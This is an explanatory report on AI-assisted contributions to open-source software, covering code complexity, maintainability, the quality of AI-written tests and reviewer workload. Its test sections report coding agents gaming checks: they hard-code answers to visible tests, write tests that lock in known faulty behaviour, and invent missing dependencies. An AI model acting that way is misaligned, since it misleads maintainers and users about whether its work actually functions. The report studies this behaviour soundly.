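The density has fallen by about 10%, although nobody has fixed any smells and the code has one more than before. (The study's own figure is smaller partly because the researchers added 1 to each density before taking logarithms, which shrinks changes in small numbers.) Someone could truthfully report that design flaws per line fell after AI adoption, and readers would wrongly conclude that AI had improved the design.

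Padding can also make code score better on smell density. If a model triples the length of a routine, as in GNOME's example, without adding a design smell, the number of smells per line falls.

Rates can also mislead by making AI-assisted code look worse. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conversation to Contribution*, studied 608 GitHub projects whose developers had stored their conversations with AI assistants. After the first conversation, the average share of commits that fixed bugs rose from 9.6% to 16.9%, but the average number of bug fixes per project fell slightly, from 17.3 to 16.1. The share rose because the average number of commits per month fell much more, from 19.2 to 7.7.

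Whether the rate or the total matters depends on who is evaluating the code. A code host pays for the amount of code it stores, and a poorly designed file takes up no more disk space than a well-designed one of the same length. Codeberg would therefore have reason to care about the extra 12.8% of code, but not about the design smells in it.

A maintainer looks after the whole program, so total complexity matters more than its density. Adding clean code lowers the density but doesn't remove any of the old cyclic dependencies. When deciding whether to accept a change, though, a maintainer needs to weigh the complexity it adds against what it does. A thousand lines may be justified for an important feature but not for a small convenience. None of these studies measured how useful the added code was, so they can't show whether the extra complexity was worthwhile.

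Users notice when a program fails or a fix takes months to arrive, but they don't see its complexity score or design smells. Complexity can cause these failures and delays, but only if it leads the maintainers to make mistakes, work more slowly or give up.

The Java result is only partly reassuring. The 95% confidence interval for the number of smells runs from a fall of 8% to a rise of 11%, so a modest increase remains possible. The analysis tool also failed on 24 projects, mostly very large ones that needed more memory than it had, and bad design does the most harm in large programs. Six months is also a short time for a design to decay. Smell density was still falling in the last month of the study, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the number of smells would eventually grow in proportion to the code.

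Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that AI tools may write more complicated code inside the parts of a program while respecting the boundaries between them, which would fit the Cursor results. They also cite those results as a sign that code got worse per line, because warnings rose by 30% and lines by only 28.6%. But the 28.6% is the average increase in lines added each month, while the 30% is the increase in all the warnings in the program, so the two figures can't be compared this way. Better evidence comes from the second model in the Cursor study, which showed no additional warnings for a given amount of code.

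### Handing the code to another developer

A more direct test of maintainability is to ask someone else to change the code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that did this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

In the first phase, 76 participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, 39 with AI assistants and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and added a search by cost to it, all without AI. Forty started from AI-assisted code and 35 from unassisted code.

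| Result of the second phase | Continued from AI-assisted code | Continued from unassisted code |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average code quality score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Average self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, nor was the difference in how much of the code the tests ran. A closer look at the code gave mixed results. 55% of the participants who received AI-assisted code made an already complicated method worse, compared with 31% of the others, but they also more often got rid of such methods entirely (20% against 9%).

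The experiment was too small to reliably detect modest effects. The researchers wanted 128 participants for the second phase but had 75, which gave them about a one in six chance of detecting what statisticians call a small effect and slightly better than even odds of detecting a medium one. The task takes about three hours, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code, so the results don't rule out a slowdown large enough to matter.

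The times are also rough. Nearly half of the participants in the whole experiment took breaks or worked over several sessions, so the researchers asked them to estimate how long they had spent.

Randomisation ensured that the developers in the second phase did not choose whose code they received. But the first developers mostly worked in the way they preferred, and the group that used AI contained slightly more beginners in Java. The experiment therefore compared code from people who didn't use AI assistants with code from people who like them and used them. A further analysis accounted for skill in Java and experience with AI, and also found no reliable effect on the time taken.

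Markus Borg, the lead author, works for CodeScene, which sells the tool that produced the code quality scores. This is a reason to be careful with those scores, but not with the times, which don't depend on them.

A larger problem is that the experiment took place in late 2024, when GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT were the most popular tools among the participants. Nobody handed the whole task to an agent. A few people relied on AI very heavily, and four of the 39 who used it added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody without AI added more than 660. The experiment is good evidence that a developer who works closely with an assistant can produce code that a stranger can extend, but weak evidence about vibe coding. All of the solutions had also passed the researchers' acceptance tests, so the second developers never had to work with code that didn't run.

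Some programmers are nonetheless wary of other people's AI-assisted code. Fang and colleagues surveyed 25 developers, most of whom used AI for their open-source work. On average, they expected other people's AI-generated code to need more maintenance than their own. They can't all be right that other developers' code is worse, but they may find their own easier because they remember what they asked the model to do, which a maintainer can't do with a stranger's pull request.

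### Handing the code to an agent

In 2026, an agent may well make the next change to the code. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) offers what it calls "a small piece of evidence" that maintainability still matters in that case, even though an agent doesn't get tired of reading. The principles that make code easier for people to maintain appear to help agents as well.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested whether agents find it harder to build on an agent's code than on a person's. The experiment worked like this:

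1. Take a real project and delete the contents of a few functions.
2. Have an agent write them again.
3. Keep the agent's version only if it passes the tests for the original functions and hasn't already solved the next task.
4. Give the agent a real problem from the project's history to solve, once starting from its own version and once from the human original.

The experiment covered four models and four collections of programming tasks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the agent solved fewer problems when it started from its own code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, from 45.2% to 32.0%. But in 36% of the 454 cases where only one of the two starting points led to success, that starting point was the agent's code.

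The researchers also found that complexity and other traditional measures of code mostly didn't predict these failures. The best predictors included small differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors. For example, the original function might reject an empty name with an error, while the agent's version replaces it with "unknown". Both may pass the existing tests, but a later change that relies on the error will fail with the agent's version.

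Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, studied longer sequences, using 100 series of three successive changes from 50 Python projects. An agent made all three changes in order, building on its own earlier work. It also attempted the second and third changes starting from the human developers' code. Across 1,996 paired attempts, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work.

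Nearly all of this disadvantage came from code that was already broken when the agent started. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's own earlier code failed tests for earlier changes. Agents never saw these tests, so they didn't know anything was wrong. When their earlier code passed all of these tests and didn't already solve the next task, agents did 2.7 points better with their own code, a difference small enough to be chance.

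This suggests that the agents' main problem was unfinished or faulty work, not correct code that was hard to extend. A maintainer who tests every change before merging it would avoid much of this problem. Someone who lets an agent make repeated changes without checking them would build on its mistakes.

The two experiments don't fully agree. In the first, the agents' code had also passed its tests, yet agents still tended to do worse with it. Perhaps those tests missed more of the small differences in behaviour. The experiments also used different tasks and models, and Patel and colleagues ran each combination of model, task and starting point only once, so some of the variation in their results is probably chance. Newer models have since overtaken the ones they used, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

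### Why adoption studies look worse than the experiment with people

The studies of Cursor and coding agents found large increases in complexity, and the experiment with human developers found no clear difference, but both findings can be correct.

A program with 30% more warnings doesn't fail 30% more often, and few of the new warnings in the earlier study of agents' bug fixes pointed to possible bugs. Fang and colleagues looked at more direct signs of trouble, such as failed automated builds and issues labelled as bugs, and found no broad deterioration after developers started using AI. Their study had no comparison group, and most of its projects were small and new, so it can't rule out a gradual decline in older ones. A complexity score likewise only predicts that people will struggle with the code. Borg and colleagues tested that kind of prediction on people and found no sign of a large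 effect, though they could have missed a smaller one.

Another difference is that everyone in the first phase of the experiment had to write the same feature. In a real project, a developer who finishes early can start on something else. If AI lets a team write three features in the time it used to take for one, the team will have three times as much new code to maintain, even if each feature is as easy to maintain as before. The Cursor study would record this as an increase in complexity, but the experiment couldn't because it fixed the amount of work in advance.

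The two designs therefore measure different effects. Adoption studies estimate what happens to a project when its developers start using a tool, including any effects of working faster and reviewing less. But projects choose whether to adopt the tool, and those that do may already be changing. A randomised experiment largely avoids that problem, but it measures the effect only for the task, tools and few hours it covers.

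The experiment is more useful to a maintainer deciding whether to merge one AI-assisted change, and the adoption studies are more useful to a team deciding whether its members may use agents every day. Neither helps the staff of a code host much. The adoption studies of Cursor and coding agents excluded projects with fewer than ten stars, but Codeberg complained mainly about projects with almost no users. Those projects may never have a second developer who has to understand the code.

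If most of the added complexity comes from the amount of code, a project can also limit it without asking who wrote the code. It could refuse pull requests above a certain size, or use SonarQube to reject any change that raises the complexity score too much. Such a rule would do less about the remaining 9% in the Cursor study, which might accumulate through many small changes that each stay within the limit.

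## Whether the tests that come with AI-written code can be trusted

Few reviewers have time to read every line of a large change closely, although opponents of a ban say that reviewers can judge the code itself. If the tests pass, reviewers can concentrate on the design and trust that the details work. That trust is misplaced if the tests are weak, and the model that wrote the code has often written the tests too.

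Tests written by recent AI agents catch planted faults about as well as tests written by people, or better. But catching planted faults doesn't show whether a program does what someone asked for, and models tend to write tests that confirm mistakes already in the code.

### What a passing test shows

A test runs part of a program and compares the outcome with an expected result. Programmers call this comparison an assertion. Whoever writes the test supplies the expected result, which can be wrong.

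Coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. A mock is a stand-in for a real component. For example, an online shop's tests might use a mock bank that approves every payment, so no real money moves. These tests are fast and convenient, but they will keep passing even if the real bank changes its replies in a way the shop's program can't handle.

The mutation score measures how well tests detect faults. A tool plants small faults in the program one at a time, for instance by changing a plus to a minus, and runs the tests after each one. The score is the share of faults that make at least one test fail.

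Suppose a library has this rule for late books: the first three days are free, and after that the fine is €2 a day. A book that is five days late should cost €4, because only two of the days count. A model misreads the rule and charges for every day once a book is more than three days late:

```
fine(days):
    if days > 3:
        return days × 2
    return 0
```

It then writes two tests based on the same misreading:

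```
fine(2) should be 0
fine(5) should be 10
```

Both tests pass and every line runs, so coverage is 100%, but the library overcharges its readers. Someone who wrote a test from the rule alone would expect `fine(5)` to be 4, and that test would fail.

Planted faults reveal a different weakness. The two tests catch only two of these four, a mutation score of 50%:

| Planted fault | Do the two tests catch it? | With tests for three and four days added |
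|---|---|---|
| `×` becomes `+` | Yes | Yes |
| `0` becomes `1` | Yes | Yes |
| `>` becomes `>=` | No | Yes |
| `3` becomes `4` | No | Yes |

No test checks the fine near the three-day limit. The model can fix this by adding two tests, which expect a fine of €0 after three days and €8 after four. The mutation score rises to 100%, but the function still charges €6 too much for every book that is more than three days late. Almost any change to the code would now make a test fail. If a maintainer fixes the function, two of the four tests will fail, so the fix will look like a mistake.

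### Tests that repeat the code's mistakes

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much a model's faulty code affects the tests it writes afterwards. They had five models, most of them small, solve short Python exercises, and kept solutions with faults that were fairly hard to detect. Each model then wrote tests both by continuing a conversation that already contained the faulty code and by starting a new one with only the exercise description.

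The model's tests caught 14% of the faults when it was shown the code and 25% when it wasn't. Average coverage was between 95% and 99% in both cases, so it didn't reflect the difference. Giving the model the description along with the code barely helped, which suggests that models rely mainly on the code once they can see it.

Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose the hardest fault to detect in each exercise. The comparison is still informative because both conditions used the same models and faults. Starting a new conversation only partly solves the problem, because a model can misread a requirement the same way twice. But a project could require all contributors to write tests from the requirement before they write the code.

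In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 merged pull requests from three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed but another test could catch. Then they had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write tests for the faulty code.

Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of these tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2% to 5% did the opposite and exposed the fault. The rest passed on both versions or failed on both. In one SciPy example, the planted fault made an ordinary function call produce an error, and the model wrote a test that expected the error.

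The procedure made this outcome more likely, because the model could revise each test up to six times to make it pass on the faulty code. Many test-generation tools work this way, though, and the same could happen when a developer tells an agent to keep going until all the tests pass. When the researchers carried the faults and tests forward through later pull requests, 83% to 91% of the tests still expected the faulty behaviour at the end.

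### How often agents add tests, and what they check

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests involving an agent with 95,759 that showed no trace of one, all from 391 Java projects between January 2025 and April 2026. For changes of the same size in a typical project, 55.0% of those with an agent changed tests, against 45.8% of those without. The raw rates were nearly equal (60.1% against 59.4%), but agents were more active in projects where fewer changes touch the tests.

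*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found a similar difference in 1.2 million commits from 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among agents' commits, 23% changed tests, compared with 13% of other commits. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026), which used the AIDev collection, suggests that tests are also becoming more common in agents' pull requests.

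Milanese and colleagues found that pull requests with an agent added new tests more often, but modified or deleted existing ones less often. This suggests that agents don't generally neglect tests, but they leave more of the upkeep to others. A project that accepts many of these changes may end up with a growing collection of tests to maintain.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI-written tests use more mocks. Hora and Robbes found that 36% of agents' commits to tests added a mock, compared with 26% of non-agent commits. They warn that mocks may make tests easier to generate but worse at checking how real components work together. Their percentages combine all the projects, so the gap could partly reflect which projects people use agents in. Milanese and colleagues compared tests within the same projects and found no reliable difference in how often a new test created a mock, but their estimate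 was imprecise and left out mocks that several tests share. Neither study checked whether the mocks were justified.

Agents' tests contain at least as many assertions as people's. *Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of two assertions in agents' tests and one in people's across nine TypeScript projects from AIDev. In the Java projects, the averages were almost identical, at 2.39 and 2.36. Of the tests added with an agent, 6.4% had no assertion or other explicit check of their own, compared with 10.6% of people's tests. Part of that gap may be because people more often put the checks in a separate routine shared by several tests.

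Counting assertions can reveal a test that checks nothing, but not one that checks for the wrong answer. Both of the library's original tests have an assertion, but one of the tests expects an incorrect result.

### What coverage can and can't show

Coverage is most useful for finding code that nobody has tested, because no test has checked a line that never ran. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,882 of the agents' pull requests in AIDev. Of those that changed the program itself, 49.6% also changed tests.

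The researchers then ran the tests for the merged pull requests they could build, with and without the agents' changes to those tests. Where agents had changed the tests, their changes raised coverage of the new code in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. Some of the Java code already had full coverage. In Python, agents had usually added tests that ran other parts of the program and missed the new lines.

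Error handling had some of the worst test coverage. In Python, 81% of the new lines in try-except blocks never ran during testing. In Java, the figure for try-catch blocks was 86%, though of only 43 lines. GNOME's reviewer complained about unnecessary blocks of this kind, and an agent's tests probably won't help a reviewer check them.

Unlike Dipongkor and colleagues, Milanese and colleagues had a human comparison group, and they found that tests covered people's new code no better. In a typical Java project, the tests ran 51.3% of the new lines in pull requests with an agent and 48.1% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures include only pull requests that also changed tests. In pull requests that changed only tests, the agents' tests ran less of the code they targeted than people's tests did (44.5% against 55.6%), but only 11 projects had such pull requests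 from both groups.

None of this shows how many faults the tests would catch. Yoshimoto and colleagues found that agents' tests raised coverage about as much as people's, but they say researchers still need to find out whether the additional assertions catch more faults.

### Planted faults

The largest set of mutation scores comes from *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* by Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026). They removed the tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and had three coding agents write new ones. They also renamed parts of each program so that the agents could rely less on tests they had seen in training. Then they planted up to 120 faults in each project.

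| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught | Lines covered | Tests that still passed after the functions were emptied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 81.8% | 92.6% | 13.5% |
| Cursor (Grok 4.6) | 77.6% | 91.3% | 12.3% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 72.4% | 87.3% | 8.1% |
| The projects' developers | 62.5% | 76.2% | 10.7% |

The tests in the last column check almost nothing, since they pass even when the functions they call do no work. Both people and agents write such tests.

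All three agents' tests caught more planted faults than the developers' tests did, partly because the agents wrote more tests. In the C++ projects, Claude Code wrote 219 tests on average, while the developers had written 49. The lead also shrinks as projects grow. In projects with fewer than 1,000 lines, Codex's tests caught 84% of the faults and the developers' tests caught 67%. In projects with 5,000 to 10,000 lines, Codex's tests did no better than the developers', and many important programs are far larger than that.

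Codeberg complained about projects that use its servers for heavy automated testing, but the agents' tests ran faster than the developers' tests. They took between 0.8 and 3.2 seconds on average, compared with 6.9 seconds for the developers' tests. How often a project runs its tests probably matters more than how long they take.

The agents in this experiment tested code that people had written and that had already passed its tests. A submission from an agent is harder to check, because the model may have misunderstood the task before it wrote either the code or the tests. Even with working code, Pasternak and colleagues examined the records of 675 Codex runs and found that in 11.1% of them Codex kept an expected result that was wrong or too weak to check what it was supposed to. In some cases, Codex had recognised the program's behaviour as an error and wrote a test that preserved it anyway.

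*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (Leith, 2026) compares tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the mostly human-written tests of Django and pandas, two long-established Python projects. Claude wrote its tests alongside the code for a tool it built over several weeks, usually without being asked for tests.

For each test, Leith undid the program change that had come with it and checked whether the test then failed. It did for 96.6% of Claude's tests, 97.7% of Django's and 95.4% of pandas's. Some of these failures were guaranteed, because a test for a new function always fails if the function is missing. Leith also planted faults in the changed lines. Run individually, Claude's tests caught 53% of them, Django's 48% and pandas's 45%. All of Claude's tests together caught 58.8% of the faults planted across the whole tool, and Django's caught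 58.3% in a part of Django of about the same size. Both figures are below those in the table, but they can't be compared directly because the two studies planted different faults in different programs.

AI agents also looked for flaws in the design of the tests, and a person checked the most serious ones. One of Claude's tests was meant to check that a search returns an exact match rather than a partial one. But the test data contained only one item, so the test still passed when Leith disabled the exact search. Serious flaws like this affected 2.0% of Claude's tests, 1.5% of Django's and 0.3% of those from pandas.

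Newer models wrote better tests. In Quay, an open-source project maintained by Red Hat, 10.3% of the tests written by older Claude models had serious flaws, compared with 3.7% of those written by models released since February 2026. Leith's results cover only Python and Claude, but they suggest that a maintainer who judges agents' tests by those from 2025 may now be too pessimistic.

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes ACH, a system Meta has used on large industrial programs. Engineers describe a concern in ordinary language, and ACH uses a model to plant realistic faults of that kind, then generates tests that catch them. Because the concern comes from engineers, the tests don't depend only on what the existing code does.

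### Tests that existed before the change

Tests that people wrote before an agent touched the program can't repeat the agent's misunderstanding. They protect well against breaking something that used to work, though how well depends on the project. In the pull requests that Charoosaei and colleagues studied, the existing tests caught 58.6% of the planted faults in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and only 16.0% in pandas. These figures probably understate how well the projects are tested, because the researchers chose pull requests with some untested lines.

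Existing tests are much less useful for new features, because they were written before the new code existed. Dipongkor and colleagues found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines agents had changed or added in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the tests ran none of the changed or added lines.

Tests can get weaker even when an agent rewrites a program in another language, which should be the best case because the old tests already describe what the new program has to do. The tests may have to be translated too. When Pasternak and colleagues had agents translate the tests of 50 C++ projects into Rust, the new tests caught fewer planted faults than the originals in 55% of the projects. An agent could therefore introduce a mistake while translating the program and, while translating the tests, lose the one that would have caught it.

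A maintainer can also check the expected results by hand, which is often quicker than reading the code. Anyone who knows the library's rule can see that €10 is too much for five days. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, recommends checking expected results against a specification or with developers. But this works only if the reviewer knows what the program should do, and it takes longer when there are many generated tests.

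### Passing the tests without doing the task

Agents sometimes pass a test without solving the problem it is meant to check. They may store the expected answers in the program, or change the test until it passes. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how agents' programs perform on tests the agents can see and on tests they can't. In one task, an agent asked to write a compiler for the C programming language produced a program that recognised the visible tests and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

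Such deliberate tricks were rare in *SpecBench*. Far more often, an agent's program handled each feature correctly on its own but failed when a test combined several of them. A reviewer who checked only the visible tests would miss both problems.

Instructions help only to some extent. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports that agents setting up software sometimes replaced a missing component with an invented one. Telling them not to made this less common but didn't prevent it. The paper also cites a finding that agents cheat more often when a task is ambiguous and its checks are faulty, so clear requirements should help too.

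The most obvious way to weaken a test is to remove all its checks. Milanese and colleagues found that, in real projects, this happened to 0.79% of the existing tests modified in pull requests involving an agent and 0.49% of those modified in other pull requests. A few projects accounted for most of the cases, and some of the checks may only have been moved to another routine, so the figures don't show that agents weaken tests more often than people do. They also leave out subtler changes, such as replacing a correct expected result with whatever the program returns.

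A maintainer can catch stored answers by running tests that the contributor's agent has never seen, and weakened tests by reviewing changes to existing tests separately. Both checks work equally well on handwritten code. A code host's staff can't run these checks on every project they store, because they don't know what each program is supposed to do.

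## What AI-assisted contributions cost reviewers

These checks take time, and most open-source projects have only a few people who can do them. AI-assisted contributions have given some maintainers far more work, but across several hundred popular projects, the number of pull requests in 2025 was only about 7% higher than expected. Workloads can also grow for reasons other than poor quality. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, got busier in 2026 even though the security reports they received had improved.

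A catalogue's ban can directly reduce its reviewers' workload, but a ban across a code host does much less for reviewers because projects can already refuse AI-assisted contributions themselves.

### Four parts of review burden

"Review burden" mixes four quantities: how many submissions arrive, how long each one takes to review, what share is worth accepting, and how much upkeep the accepted changes need later. A simple formula connects them:

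```
total hours = N × (t + a × u)
```

Here N is the number of submissions, t is the time it takes to review one, a is the share that maintainers accept, and u is the upkeep that each accepted change needs.

| Invented example | N | t | a | u | Total hours | Hours per accepted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 2 | 40% | 1 | 240 | 6 |
| Three times as many submissions | 300 | 2 | 40% | 1 | 720 | 6 |
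| Fewer good submissions | 100 | 2 | 20% | 1 | 220 | 11 |
| Submissions that take longer to judge | 100 | 4 | 40% | 1 | 440 | 11 |

If the number of submissions triples and their average quality stays the same, each accepted change still takes six hours, but the maintainers need 480 more hours in total. If the share of good submissions halves, the total hours fall slightly because there is less accepted code to maintain, but the maintainers get half as many useful changes for nearly the same work.

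Reviewing a change mostly takes time once, while maintaining it takes time for as long as the code stays in the program. In the studies described earlier, projects that adopted AI tools ended up with more code and higher complexity scores, so their maintenance work has probably increased, though the studies didn't measure it in hours.

### How many more submissions arrive

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 294 repositories with at least 5,000 stars each. ("Slop" is slang for low-quality generated content, and a DDoS attack disables a website by flooding it with requests.) The researchers fitted a statistical model to the weekly pattern of pull requests in 2023 and 2024, then used it to forecast 2025 as if nothing had changed. They treated the gap between the forecast and what happened as the effect of AI.

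| 2025 compared with the forecast | All contributors | Repeat contributors | One-time contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per week | +520 (6.8%) | +497 (6.9%) | +25 (5.8%) |
| Share merged | −1.1% | −3.5% | −18.2% |

People who contributed more than once sent about 95% of the additional pull requests in these projects, although maintainers often complain about strangers who send one AI-generated change and disappear. The merge rate for one-time contributors fell to roughly 40%, below the expected 50%.

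The method has no comparison group, so it attributes everything that changed in 2025 to AI. The merge rates are also inconsistent. If the rate fell by 3.5% for repeat contributors and 18.2% for one-time contributors, the overall fall should be between the two, not 1.1%. The researchers forecast each series separately, and the mismatch suggests that the forecasts are off by at least a few percent.

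A few busy projects may account for much of the increase. Kibana, a tool for displaying data, received 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025. That is a rise of 181, compared with an estimated excess of 520 for all 294 repositories. Kibana's team saw a 50% increase, while the average increase was 7%.

The data stop in December 2025, and the worst submissions seem to have become more common since then. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop in the title or with a label. After removing false matches, it found 1,786 from 76 repositories. People opened 62 of these in January 2026 and 327 to 342 a month from May to July.

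These numbers are a lower bound, because many maintainers close a bad submission without labelling it. Some of the rise may come from the word "slop" becoming more popular. Two projects, Transformers and Click, received 42% of the marked pull requests, and half of the 76 repositories had fewer than five.

Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 submissions, as expected, since they had marked them as slop. The median submission changed 37 lines and drew one comment. Rejected submissions stayed open for a median of about six and a half hours, though this doesn't measure how long anyone worked on them. Most probably took little time to reject, but the largest 5% each changed more than 1,500 lines, and a maintainer who tried to review one of those properly could spend a day on it.

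### Who reviews agents' pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted the recorded reviews of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in AIDev, the dataset that several of the defect studies used.

| Recorded reviews | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| Only by agents | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| Only by people | 1,316 | 3.9% |
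| By both | 4,034 | 12.0% |

People left no recorded review on 84% of the agents' pull requests, but they may still have spent time checking the code. A maintainer can read a change, find nothing wrong and merge it without writing a comment. The developer who gave the agent its task may have checked the code before opening the pull request, or two colleagues may have discussed it in a chat.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because Duma and colleagues counted short remarks such as "thanks" as reviews. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, compared with 1.6% on people's own pull requests.

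Most of the agents' pull requests lacked human reviews because of where people used agents. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing about the same share of each (30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the people's). In the remaining repositories, a person took part in reviewing only about 10% of the agents' pull requests.

Newer data suggest that maintainers have become less willing to merge agents' work unchecked. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for people's pull requests. The added review is good for the code, but each agent's pull request now tends to take more of a reviewer's time.

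That person is often the developer who started the agent. In the same study, this developer was the only person who had examined 40.1% of the agents' pull requests; the comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than people's depends on whether this developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. The distinction matters for maintainers' workload, because a developer who checks an agent's output before anyone else sees it does work that maintainers would otherwise have to do.

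### Merge rates

The share of submissions worth accepting is hard to measure, so researchers usually look at the share that maintainers merged. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 to 567 that the same developers made without an agent in the same 157 projects.

| | With Claude Code | Without an agent |
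|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Merged without revision | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |
| Median lines added | 48 | 24 |
| Median length of the description | 355 words | 56 words |

The percentages for unrevised changes refer to merged pull requests only. To get 100 merged changes, a project would need about 119 submissions made with Claude Code or 110 made without it. That is a modest increase, and when changes did need revising, the amount of revision didn't differ reliably. But reviewers also had to read descriptions more than six times as long, and the pull requests made with Claude Code more often served several purposes at once (39.9% against 12.2%).

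Because each developer appears in both groups, differences in skill or reputation can't explain much of the gap. Poor code may not explain it either. Of the 92 rejected pull requests made with Claude Code, 59 were closed without explanation, and only four had a recorded technical fault such as a bad design or a new bug. Others had become unnecessary because someone had solved the problem differently.

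These developers probably knew their projects well, since half of their merged changes went in within about an hour. Strangers may do much worse. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which used AIDev, only 59.0% of Claude Code's pull requests were merged. Other agents ranged from 43.0% for Copilot to 82.6% for Codex. Watanabe and colleagues' rate may be so much higher because they left out pull requests that were still open and developers without enough unaided work to compare.

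Merge rates also reflect what maintainers think of the sender. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2021 study, from before today's coding agents, in which maintainers merged 37% of bots' pull requests and 73% of people's. Maintainers may reject some of the agents' pull requests out of the same distrust.

Review work is also unevenly distributed. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 28.3% of agents' pull requests almost immediately, mostly small, well-defined changes. The rest led to longer discussions and were less likely to be accepted (68.7%). Authors abandoned 3.8% after a person had given feedback. This wastes all of the reviewer's effort but seems to be fairly rare.

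### Rework by experienced developers

If AI helps beginners write more code, experienced developers may have to spend more time correcting it. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, using the first version of GitHub Copilot, which could only complete code. Its preview, released in June 2021, officially supported five programming languages. The researchers used difference-in-differences on data from July 2020 to July 2022 to compare 1,660 Microsoft-owned open-source projects in those languages with 1,095 in other languages.

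Projects in languages that Copilot supported received 4.3% more pull requests than expected. For a given number of pull requests, developers added 2.4% more commits after the initial submission, which the researchers used as a measure of rework. The researchers also followed 1,699 individual contributors. The quarter who were most active before Copilot made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests, about ten more per person each year. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits.

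These results fit the complaint that AI shifts work onto the most experienced people, but they are weaker than they look. The researchers couldn't see who used Copilot. People who are unusually active or quiet one year tend to return toward their usual level the next, and the comparison with other languages may not fully remove this effect. The difference in reviewing between the most active contributors and everyone else was statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

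Extra commits after submission can also come from stricter reviewers, not just worse code. Ten more reviews a year is a small change for people who were already doing about 166. The study covers an early completion tool in a company's projects, where reviewing is often part of someone's job, which is very different from a volunteer facing an agent's 5,000-line submission.

### GNOME and Drupal

On some days, GNOME's reviewer read 15,000 lines of code in about six hours, or roughly 40 lines a minute. Nobody can study code closely at that speed, so every unnecessary line makes him more likely to miss something important.

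AI was only one reason for his workload. According to the same post on GNOME's blog, submissions were growing every month as more people joined. A reader complained in a comment that developers abandon their extensions, which other people then copy and submit under slightly different names. The reader knew of about half a dozen extensions that did the same thing. A ban on AI would leave reviewers with all of these duplicates.

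The examples from Drupal, a free system for building websites, give a better idea of what one bad submission can cost. They appear in a proposal on Drupal's website to ban generated code from the core of the system:

- Someone submitted a 5,000-line vibe-coded change to Canvas, a tool for designing pages. It rebuilt Drupal's existing system for resizing images as if that system didn't exist. Five of the people who can merge changes into Drupal's core responded to the issue, and developers eventually restarted the work from scratch.
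- A 4,500-line change to Canvas rebuilt part of Views, Drupal's existing tool for making lists of content. A core developer tried to review it and wrote 121 comments.
- A long, detailed and plausible bug report about how Drupal displays pages also took up developers' time.

The maintainer who collected these examples wrote that they had "wasted hours of people's time". If each of the 121 comments took five minutes, the comments alone took about ten hours. Both changes came from a director at Acquia, a company that works with Drupal, so the problem isn't limited to anonymous beginners. A contributor in that position may be harder to refuse. The first maintainer to reply to the 5,000-line change stopped reviewing once he realised it was vibe-coded, then felt he had to ask whether that was fair.

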